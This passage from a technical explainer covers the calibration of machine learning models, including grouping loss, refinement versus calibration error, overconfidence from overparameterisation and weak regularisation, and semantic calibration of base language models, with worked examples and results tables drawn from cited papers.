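| Calibration error | $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$ | 0.154 |
| Grouping loss | $\tfrac12(0.95-0.7)^2 + \tfrac12(0.45-0.7)^2 = 0.0625$ | 0.168 |
| Irreducible loss | $\tfrac12(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac12(0.45 \times 0.55) = 0.1475$ | 0.443 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.765 |

Restating every confidence as 0.7 makes the model perfectly calibrated and lowers the Brier score to 0.21 by removing the 0.04 of calibration error. All 300 errors remain, 275 of them in the weaker group, and each has the same confidence as the 700 right answers. For the stronger group, the restated confidence is worse than before because it is 25 points too low instead of 5.

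Giving 0.95 to one group and 0.45 to the other would also remove the 0.0625, but that requires a signal that separates the groups, and the confidence doesn't contain one. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes the same point about standard recalibration methods, which map a single score to a single probability and so cannot distinguish examples with identical scores.

A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, and its calibration gives no information about which ones. If 900 of 1,000 such answers are right, each of the 1,000 may have had a 90% chance of being right, or 900 may have been certain to be right and 100 certain to be wrong. In both cases the calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.09. But in the first case the 0.09 is all irreducible, while in the second it is all grouping loss, and a good enough signal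 would identify every error.

The split between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on what counts as the input. A written answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so if $X$ contains both the question and the answer, $Q$ is 0 or 1, the irreducible loss is zero, and all of the refinement error is grouping loss. The 0.1475 in the example is irreducible only for someone who can observe just the group.

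### A lower bound on grouping loss

Anyone with enough graded answers can estimate calibration error, because it depends only on the share of right answers at each confidence. Grouping loss depends on $Q$, which nobody observes, since each input usually comes with a single outcome. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a way to bound it from below. They take all the cases with the same confidence, sort them into regions by features of the input, and compute the share of right answers in each region. If the shares differ, the underlying probabilities must differ too. With $R$ for the region, the Brier grouping loss splits into

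$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S,R] \mid S)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid S,R)\bigr].$$

The first term is the variance between regions, which we can estimate by counting. The second term, the variance within regions, is unknown but cannot be negative, so the first term is a lower bound on their sum.

Suppose a feature sorts the thousand answers imperfectly into two regions, one with 80% of the stronger group and 20% of the weaker, and the other with the reverse. The regions are then 85% and 55% right. The variance between them is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and the remaining 0.04 of the grouping loss is undetected within the regions. A better feature would raise the bound towards 0.0625.

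Small samples distort the estimate upwards. If every answer had a 0.7 chance of being right, regions of 30 answers would still show different shares by luck, with a variance of about $0.21/30 = 0.007$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise. For one confidence level with $n$ cases and a share $\hat c$ right, and regions of $n_j$ cases with shares $\hat\mu_j$, they compute

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(\hat\mu_j-\hat c)^2 - \left[\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j-1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}\right].$$

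Cases in the same bin have slightly different confidences, and their accuracy may differ for that reason alone, so the method also subtracts the variance of a smooth calibration curve within each bin. It chooses the regions by fitting a decision tree to the activations in the network's next-to-last layer. It fits the tree on one half of the data and does the counting on the other, because testing the tree on its own training data would produce spurious differences.

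Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the estimator to image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They tested the classifiers on new photographs of the same kind (ImageNet-1K) and on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also tested BART, a language model, on judging whether a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" was true of a given question. BART's fine-tuning had covered five of the ten topics. For recalibration they used isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing remapping of the model's confidence scores.

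| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration error, before and after recalibration | Grouping loss (lower bound), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017, 0.000 | 0.036, 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044, 0.000 | 0.019, 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-1K | 82.1% | 0.028, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.002 |
| BART, topics seen in fine-tuning | 88.2% | 0.026, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
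| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091, 0.000 | 0.015, 0.015 |

A grouping loss of 0.036 is substantial, because it means that among images with the same confidence, the chance of a right answer varies with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. ConvNeXt Tiny had more grouping loss than calibration error on the renditions, so a reliability diagram would not have shown the larger of the two. ViT B-16 was about as accurate and had roughly half the grouping loss.

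Unfamiliar data seem to make the difference. On the ordinary photographs no network's estimate exceeded 0.003, and BART had none on the topics it had seen. (A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, since the tree may have missed the relevant groups.)

Recalibration reduced the calibration error to zero and barely changed the grouping loss, as theory predicts. Remapping confidences leaves the grouping loss unchanged if distinct confidences stay distinct, and can only increase it if some are merged.

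### Grouping loss in generated answers

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to models that write out their answers. It uses about 10,000 questions on each of three subjects (people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of songs) from the YAGO database of facts, and measures confidence both as a stated probability and as agreement among samples. Its Brier score adds the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", so its figures are on twice the scale used above.

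The clearest case was the stated confidence of Mistral-7B, an open model, on questions about composers. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.947 to 0.0004, but the grouping loss only fell from 0.096 to 0.091. Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representations, and recalibrated each group separately. This cut the grouping loss to 0.009 and the Brier score from 0.341 to 0.266. In the other 16 combinations of model, confidence measure and subject, the initial grouping loss was below 0.05. On long open-ended answers, the group-by-group method had no advantage over ordinary recalibration.

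A model can have a low estimated grouping loss and still be badly calibrated for some groups. Chen and colleagues measured Mistral-7B's confidence in birth years by the agreement among its sampled answers. The reliability diagram lay close to the diagonal, and the estimated grouping loss was only 0.002. But calibration was satisfactory for questions about Americans and French people and very poor for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people. Averaging over all questions can mask large errors in one group, and the estimate is only a lower bound on the grouping loss.

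### When recalibration changes no decision

Suppose a user gains 3 points by acting on a right answer and loses 7 by acting on a wrong one. Acting then gains points on average only if the chance of a right answer is above 0.7. Acting on all thousand answers earns $700 \times 3 - 300 \times 7 = 0$ points. Restating the confidence as 0.7 correctly shows the user that acting and not acting are equally good on average, but it gains the user no points. Acting only on the stronger group would earn $475 \times 3 - 25 \times 7 = 1{,}250$ points.

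*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating and then applying the right threshold is the best strategy that uses the confidence alone. The remaining shortfall comes from grouping loss, and it matters most where the calibrated probability is near the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, the shortfall per answer is the total stake (here 3 + 7 = 10 points) multiplied by a factor between $\text{GL}$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt{\text{GL}}$. With a grouping loss of 0.0625, the shortfall is between 0.625 and 1.25 points, and in the example it is 1.25.

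They tested this with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Of five recalibration methods, some of them more elaborate, isotonic regression improved decisions the most. Retraining the last layer improved decisions more than recalibration did, and so did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's output. One version of the second-model approach took about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression, which takes very little. The estimated shortfall from grouping loss accounted for about half of the variation in these extra gains, while ECE, the Brier score and the area under the curve each accounted for a tenth at most. A developer can therefore use this estimate to judge whether more training is worth the extra computing.

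### Refine, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues turn the idea of a best remapping into an exact definition. For any proper loss $\ell$ and model $f$,

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)],$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] - \min_g \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)],$$

where $g$ runs over all remappings of the model's probabilities, for any number of classes. The post-processing gap of Błasiok and colleagues is the same difference with only gentle remappings allowed.

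The definition also lets us measure both errors by fitting a remapping on held-out data and comparing the loss before and after. An unrestricted remapping could memorise the held-out outcomes, so Berta and colleagues fit only one number, a temperature. Their estimate of refinement error therefore includes any miscalibration that a temperature cannot correct.

They tracked the two errors while training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Calibration error reached its minimum first, while refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest at a point between the two minima. For this illustration, they turned off weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to make the effect easier to see.

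Developers commonly keep the version of a network that had the lowest loss on validation data. Berta and colleagues propose keeping the version with the lowest refinement error instead, then repairing its calibration. They compared the two rules for two networks on three image datasets, with ten runs each. They fitted a temperature to the chosen version under both rules, so any difference in the results comes only from which version they kept.

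| Dataset and network | Log loss, lowest-loss version | Log loss, lowest-refinement version | Accuracy under the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6%, 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9%, 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2%, 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4%, 78.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9%, 97.0% |
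| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3%, 97.3% |

The gains are 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR sets and negligible on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100, so the improvement there came from better probabilities rather than from getting more answers right. Berta and colleagues also tested three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. The new rule helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on the smaller ones were noisy.

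Their theoretical analysis uses logistic regression on two bell-shaped classes of equal size to explain why the two minima need not coincide. The direction of the model's weight vector determines both its error rate and its refinement error, while the vector's length affects only calibration. If the vector is twice as long as it should be, a prediction with a logit of 2 has a confidence of 0.88, but the true logit is 1 and the true probability is 0.73. Halving the vector's length corrects every predicted probability and leaves the refinement error unchanged. Training does not ensure that the length is right when the direction is best.

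In this model, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first when most input features are about equally informative, as it did with the images, while refinement error does when a few good features are mixed with many poor ones. Choosing the strength of regularisation by refinement error lowered the cross-entropy by 2% in one worked case and by up to 25% in others. Berta and colleagues did not test language models, but they cite work by Rishabh Ranjan and others in which a similar rule improved models tuned to follow instructions.

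## Overparameterisation and overfitting

Cross-entropy training tends to make a logistic model's weight vector too long, which makes the model overconfident. The tendency is strongest in overparameterised models, which have enough weights to fit every label in the training set, including the wrong ones. When a model can fit the data perfectly, no weight vector of finite length minimises the loss.

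### A loss that keeps falling

For a training example with two possible labels, let $z$ be the right label's logit minus the other's. The model's confidence in the right label is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is minus the probability of the wrong label. That probability is never zero, so increasing $z$ always lowers the loss.

Suppose a network fits every training example with a lead of $z$. On new examples, its top-ranked label has the same lead but is wrong one time in ten.

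| Logit lead | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new examples | ECE on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The loss on new examples is lowest at a lead of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. That point cannot be identified from the training loss. As the lead grows further, confidence tends to 1 on both right and wrong answers, and the ECE tends to the error rate, here 0.1. Real networks have a different lead on every example, but Carrell and colleagues point out that the limit is the same for any overparameterised network that trains on cross-entropy for long enough.

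The approach to that limit is slow. Each step of gradient descent raises the lead in proportion to the slope, which is roughly $e^{-z}$ once $z$ is large. The equation $dz/dt = e^{-z}$ has the solution $z \approx \ln t$, so the lead grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while the training loss shrinks like $1/t$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for logistic regression on linearly separable data, meaning data that some straight boundary divides without error. After $t$ steps the weight vector is

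$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. If even one validation example lies on the wrong side of the final boundary, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to $\ln t$. Other training methods, such as the popular Adam, can settle on a different direction. But any method that drives the loss to zero on separable data has to make the weights grow without limit.

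The theorem covers linear models and a few restricted cases of deep networks. Soudry and colleagues also trained a standard convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset without a weight penalty and found the same pattern.

| Passes over the data | Length of weight vector | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
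| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" attributes the model's rising validation loss to the growing norm of its weights, and argues that the model is not getting worse. This is true of the labels it predicts but not of its probabilities. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the classification error hardly changed, while the validation loss rose by half.

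### Depth and width in image classifiers

Guo and colleagues noticed the problem in 2017 when they compared old and new image classifiers on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This surprised them because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks.

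They then varied the size of a ResNet in two ways. In one series they added layers while keeping 64 filters (pattern detectors) in each, and in the other they kept 14 layers and added filters. ECE grew substantially in both series. They explain this with the same reasoning as the calculation above. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can become more confident than a smaller one. They added that they could not claim causality.

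In one of their training runs, a 110-layer ResNet began to overfit on log loss while its accuracy was still improving. When they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) after 250 passes through the training data, test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the following passes, log loss rose again while error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the overfitting.

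The link between size and miscalibration is not a general rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less with size than in earlier generations. They concluded that architecture matters a great deal, because neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences.

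*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared very small image networks and found the worst calibration in the middle of the size range. A network with 22,000 parameters had an ECE of 0.013 and 42% accuracy, while one with 1.2 million had an ECE of 0.110 and 72% accuracy. The smallest network's low ECE overstates how well calibrated it is, because the score comes mainly from an average confidence that happens to match the average accuracy.

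### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell and colleagues offer a better predictor than size. In their experiments, the difference between a network's ECE on test data and on training data was never larger than the difference between its error rates on the two:

$$|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}| \le |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|.$$

Training ECE was close to zero throughout, so a network that makes about as many errors on new data as on its training data should be well calibrated on both. Overconfident networks can have near-zero training ECE because a network that gives every training label a probability near 1, and gets every one right, is calibrated on those data. Minimising the proper loss has calibrated the network on the training images, and its overconfidence appears only on images it has not seen.

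Separating the effect of the network from the effect of the data required an almost unlimited supply of images. The experiment used only the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. One group of networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 passes. The other group made the same number of updates but trained on 10,000 new images in each pass, so it saw a million images once each. Neither group used data augmentation, which alters training images to create more variety.

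A vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, was well calibrated early in the repeated-data run. Up to about the thousandth batch, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even while its test error was above 20%. Then its training and test error rates separated. The network began to make most of its predictions with confidence above 0.9, and by batch 4,032 its training ECE was near zero and its test ECE was close to its test error. In the run on fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Across eight more networks, each trained to the end on a fixed set of between 500 and 10,000 images, final ECE rose almost linearly with test error.

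The inequality held at every stage of training for several network designs, including ResNets, vision transformers and older convolutional networks, and again in a ten-class version with 25,000 images. It is an observed regularity rather than a theorem, and Carrell and colleagues expect exceptions. A gap between the error rates also does not always mean poor calibration on new data. In the calculation with one error in ten, that gap is 10 points in every row, yet the ECE on new examples is zero at a lead of 2.2. At that lead, the network is instead underconfident by 10 points on its training data, because it assigns a probability of 0.9 to labels that are all correct.

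### Overconfidence with plenty of data

A model can be overconfident without memorising anything. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ask whether size explains why one of Guo's networks had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. They study logistic regression in a favourable setting, where the labels follow a logistic model with a true weight vector $w_\star$, the inputs are normally distributed, and the number of examples $n$ is many times the number of weights $d$. Without a penalty on the weights, the fitted model is still overconfident at every probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

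This result holds when $n$ and $d$ are both large and their ratio is fixed. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics gives random errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ that are about as likely to be towards underconfidence as overconfidence. Simulations with 100 weights and 4 to 100 examples per weight agreed almost exactly with the theory for large $n$ and $d$.

Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weight vector, $\theta$ the angle between it and $w_\star$, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $Z$ a standard normal variable. The overconfidence at a predicted probability $p$ is

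$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the model's logit, and the expectation is the true frequency of the label among all cases with that prediction.

If the fitted vector points in the right direction, $\theta$ is zero and the term with $Z$ disappears. The true logit is then the model's logit multiplied by $\|w_\star\|/\|\hat w\|$, as in the earlier example of a vector twice as long as it should be.

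An error in direction leaves only part of the true signal, the factor $\cos\theta$, in the model's logit. The rest depends on features of the input that the model ignores, so it acts as noise. This noise averages to zero in logits but still shifts the average probability, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. A downward swing therefore lowers the probability more than an equal upward swing raises it, which moves the true frequency towards one half.

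For a true vector of length 2 and a prediction of 0.9, the formula gives:

| Fitted weight vector | True frequency at a prediction of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Right length, right direction | 0.90 |
| 1.5 times too long, right direction | 0.81 |
| Right length, 37 degrees off | 0.80 |
| 1.5 times too long, 37 degrees off | 0.71 |

Noise in the training labels causes both faults. It pushes the fitted vector slightly along each of the many directions that do not matter, which both turns and lengthens it. If the true vector has length 1 and there are 100 examples per weight, the fitted vector is about 3% too long and 12 degrees off, by the approximation for small $d/n$. Events predicted with probability 0.75 then happen about 73.6% of the time, and the two faults contribute about equally to the shortfall.

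Dividing the logits by a temperature is the same as shortening the weight vector, so it can exactly correct excess length but cannot change the vector's direction. When the direction is wrong, shortening the vector further removes nearly all of the resulting overconfidence. For the vector of the right length that is 37 degrees off, a temperature of about 1.6 brings every prediction to within one percentage point of the true frequency. But that model labels only about 71% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for a vector in the right direction, and no temperature closes that gap. In the earlier decomposition, the wrong direction adds both calibration error and refinement error, and a temperature removes only the calibration error.

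Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove a general version. They consider Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, with both numbers fitted on held-out data. Suppose the labels follow a probit model, whose S-shaped curve is the cumulative normal distribution and nearly matches the logistic one. As the held-out set grows, Platt scaling then converges to the best of all possible remappings of the logit. For a true vector of length 1, the multiplier it converges to is

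$$A = \frac{\cos\theta}{\|\hat w\|\sqrt{1 + a^2\sin^2\theta}},$$

where $a$ is the steepness of the probit curve. The larger the angle, the more the logits have to shrink. If the curve is symmetric about zero, the added number is zero and Platt scaling reduces to a temperature.

Berta and colleagues give an even simpler rule for two bell-shaped classes of equal size. The model is calibrated exactly when its weight vector has length $\|w_\star\|\cos\theta$, where $w_\star$ is the true weight vector and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. A vector 37 degrees from the true one should therefore be about 80% as long.

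Fitting the correction well requires enough held-out labels. In one of Li and Sur's tests, which used ResNet image features and simulated labels, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.124 to 0.056 with 100 held-out labels and to 0.026 with 500.

Bai and colleagues checked how far their result depends on its assumptions. They ran logistic regression on five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features, and again found overconfidence. It was worse when they replaced the real labels with ones generated from the fitted model itself, so a mismatch between model and data cannot be the cause. They also showed that the fitted model can be underconfident if labels follow a curve that steepens just above 0.5 instead of flattening, though in their simulation this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

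### The strength of regularisation

Most practitioners put some penalty on large weights, and its strength can determine whether a model is overconfident. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated this effect for logistic regression on labels from a probit model. The model was overconfident with almost no penalty and underconfident with a strong one.

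Their calculations without a penalty connect separable data and noisy estimates, the two causes of overconfidence. In a case with very noisy labels, the training data were separable whenever there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per weight. The weights then grew without limit, and predictions of 0.75 came true only half the time. A model can therefore have more than twice as many examples as weights and still fit all of its labels. Above the threshold, overconfidence declined as the data increased, but it levelled off at about 0.001 instead of reaching zero, because the logistic curve differs slightly from the curve that generated the labels.

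Practitioners usually choose the penalty by testing several values on validation data. Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the value with the lowest validation error against choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. The two choices gave nearly the same test error and loss. Choosing by loss usually made the model much less overconfident, but with plentiful, noisy data it made the model more overconfident. Better calibration did not mean better individual forecasts. Among cases to which the model assigned a probability of 0.75, the best probabilities computable from the training data were more widely spread when the penalty was chosen by loss, and grouping loss measures this kind of spread.

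In deep networks, too, the penalty that gives the best accuracy can be too weak for the best calibration. When Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet, its ECE kept falling well beyond the setting that gave the highest accuracy. Weight decay limits the logits indirectly by shrinking the weights, whereas label smoothing changes the targets so that the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the correct class's logit and the others.

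### One pass over a large body of text

Language models are far larger than any of these image classifiers, yet pretraining generally does not leave them with the extreme overconfidence that extrapolating the 2017 trend would suggest. The main reason is that pretraining typically goes through its text only once or slightly more. Each batch is new to the model when the loss is computed, so the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new text, and overconfidence raises it immediately. The same was true of Carrell's networks trained on fresh images.

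Text is also hard to separate because the same few words can continue in many ways. If one continuation follows nine times in ten, its best lead over all the others together is again 2.2, not infinity. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimate the irreducible loss on recent web text at about 0.26 to 0.33 per byte. When they fitted corrections to the token probabilities of 45 versions of open models, the log loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%, so the models can have little miscalibration of the kind those corrections can detect.

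This protection weakens when a model trains on the same text again. A passage of several hundred words is almost always unique, so a large model can memorise how it continues, which lowers the training loss on the second pass without improving predictions on new text. Enough repetition over a small dataset recreates the conditions of the image experiments. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small set of examples, and Berta and colleagues cite studies in which well-calibrated pretrained models lost their calibration that way.

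Model size alone has no consistent effect on calibration in language models. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between the accuracy of base models and their calibration error. Cao estimates that the calibration error of generated text shrinks so slowly that cutting it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that several earlier studies did find larger models better calibrated. In its own tests, the confidence scores of larger models were only slightly more robust to changes in wording, and the improvement varied with the model and the method.

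Some of the apparent improvement in calibration with model size comes from higher accuracy alone. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. ECE was lower in the larger models because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

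*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed this advantage by comparing three models only on exam questions where all three gave the same answer, so each had an accuracy of 54%. On these questions, the Brier score got worse with each increase in model size. The comparison covers very few models, and questions on which they all agree tend to be either very easy or very hard. The Brier score also combines calibration with refinement, so the result does not prove that the larger models were more overconfident. It suggests, however, that a larger model can have a lower ECE and still have less reliable confidence on the questions that it and the smaller models answer alike.

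## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers in base models

A base model's token probabilities are usually well calibrated, but a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and no single token probability covers them all.

Suppose a small base model has six possible replies to "What is the capital of France?"

| Reply | Probability | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| It's Paris | 0.21 | 0.18 |
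| The capital of France is Paris | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Rome | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| It's Rome | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The capital of France is Rome | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The likeliest reply has a probability of only 0.35, but the model names Paris 70% of the time. The first token is no better as a guide, since "It's" has a probability of 0.30 and can lead to either city. (The last column belongs to the theory below.)

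### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues use a function $B$ that sorts every possible answer into a group. If the groups are meanings, the three Paris replies form one group and the three Rome replies another. For a question $x$, the probability of group $k$ is the sum over all complete answers $z$ in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The largest of these sums is the semantic confidence, here 0.70, and its group is the model's prediction. This turns the language model into an ordinary classifier whose classes are meanings, so the usual definition of calibration applies to it. Agreement among sampled answers estimates the semantic confidence.

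### One theorem and two conjectures

If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made any such change that is easy to learn. Only one of the three steps in their argument has a full proof.

| Step | Status |
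|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction based on its semantic confidence lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no correction undone that the model could easily learn | Conjecture, with a proof of a weaker statement about the best network of a given size |
| The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own spread of answers | Conjecture, with a proof that the corrected model is easy to compute |

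The proved step applies the rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues separately at each level of semantic confidence. Among questions with semantic confidence $c$, let $a$ be the share on which the top answer is right. Multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by $e^\tau$, then rescale so that the total is one. As in the earlier calculation, the slope of the expected log loss at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so some value of $\tau$ lowers the loss whenever $a \ne c$. The loss is convex in $\tau$, so no value lowers it when $a = c$. A model is therefore calibrated at every level if no such rescaling lowers its loss.

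For $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best factor $e^\tau$ is 0.643. It gives the last column of the table, where the probabilities of the Paris replies add up to 0.60. The expected loss falls by 0.023 per answer, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.6 and 0.7.

### What the model has to predict before it writes

A language model cannot apply this factor to whole answers, because it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the correction becomes a simple change to each next-token probability. The corrected probability of token $z_i$ is proportional to

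$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

where $z_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written, and $g_i$ is the chance that an answer continuing with $z_i$ will end up in the top group.

In the example, $g$ is 1 after "Paris", 0.7 after "It's" or "The", and 0 after "Rome", so the square bracket is 0.643, 0.75 and 1 respectively. After rescaling, the probability of starting with "Paris" falls from 0.35 to 0.30, the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the probabilities of "It's" and "The" stay the same. If the reply starts with "It's", the same rule lowers the probability that "Paris" follows from 0.7 to 0.6.

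The model already computes everything in this formula except $g$ and the semantic confidence, which determines $\tau$. So it needs to predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give its most likely answer, but not whether that answer is correct. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less plausible for a ten-step mathematics problem, where the model has no result until it has worked through the steps.

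Nakkiran and colleagues test this condition in practice by checking whether the model can learn, with a small add-on to its weights, to output its own distribution of final answers as soon as it has read the question. The test needs no answer key, so in principle a developer could use it to predict calibration on questions that nobody has graded.

Even if both conjectures hold, the theory covers only the probability of the most common answer. Calibration over all the meanings at once would need a separate correction for every possible distribution of answers, which is too many to learn. To be calibrated on each kind of question and not just on average, the model must also be able to distinguish between the kinds.

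### Testing base models on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested 28 base models as well as versions with further training. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard).

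Every prompt began with five solved examples that led the model to answer with a word or number, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics questions only, after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question from the model's unmodified probabilities. A program extracted the final number from most of the mathematics answers, while another language model shortened the longer replies and grouped the factual ones by meaning. They measured miscalibration with a version of ECE that replaces separate bins with a moving average about 0.05 wide.

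Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as the largest. The errors for three base models from the Qwen3 family on OpenMathInstruct are typical of the pattern:

| Base model | Word or number | Full sentence | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
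| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

The full-sentence results matter most for the theory. The five solved examples deliberately varied their sentence structure, so the models phrased the same answer in many ways, yet they remained calibrated over meanings. The table also rules out mathematics itself as the cause of the miscalibration, since the same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered without reasoning first.

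Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated. This does not necessarily conflict with the new results, because those studies measured the probability of a single answer letter rather than agreement among written answers.

Chain-of-thought made the base models underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. If that happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays around 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K. Chain-of-thought in base models is therefore unlikely to cause confident wrong answers, at least if the user takes the most common answer.

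They also tested the condition that a model can predict its answers in advance. They trained an add-on to predict the model's own answers on GSM8K for each of 15 combinations of five Qwen2.5 base models and the three answer styles, then measured how far its predictions were from the true spread of answers. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well. All five chain-of-thought cases had poor predictions and high calibration error, and so did the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The smallest model's result is useful evidence because it is the only failure that does not involve reasoning. But 15 points from one model family and one question set are a small sample, and most of the correlation could come from the difference between reasoning and direct answers.

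Base models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is because developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers often judge models by accuracy alone.

### Drift in long texts

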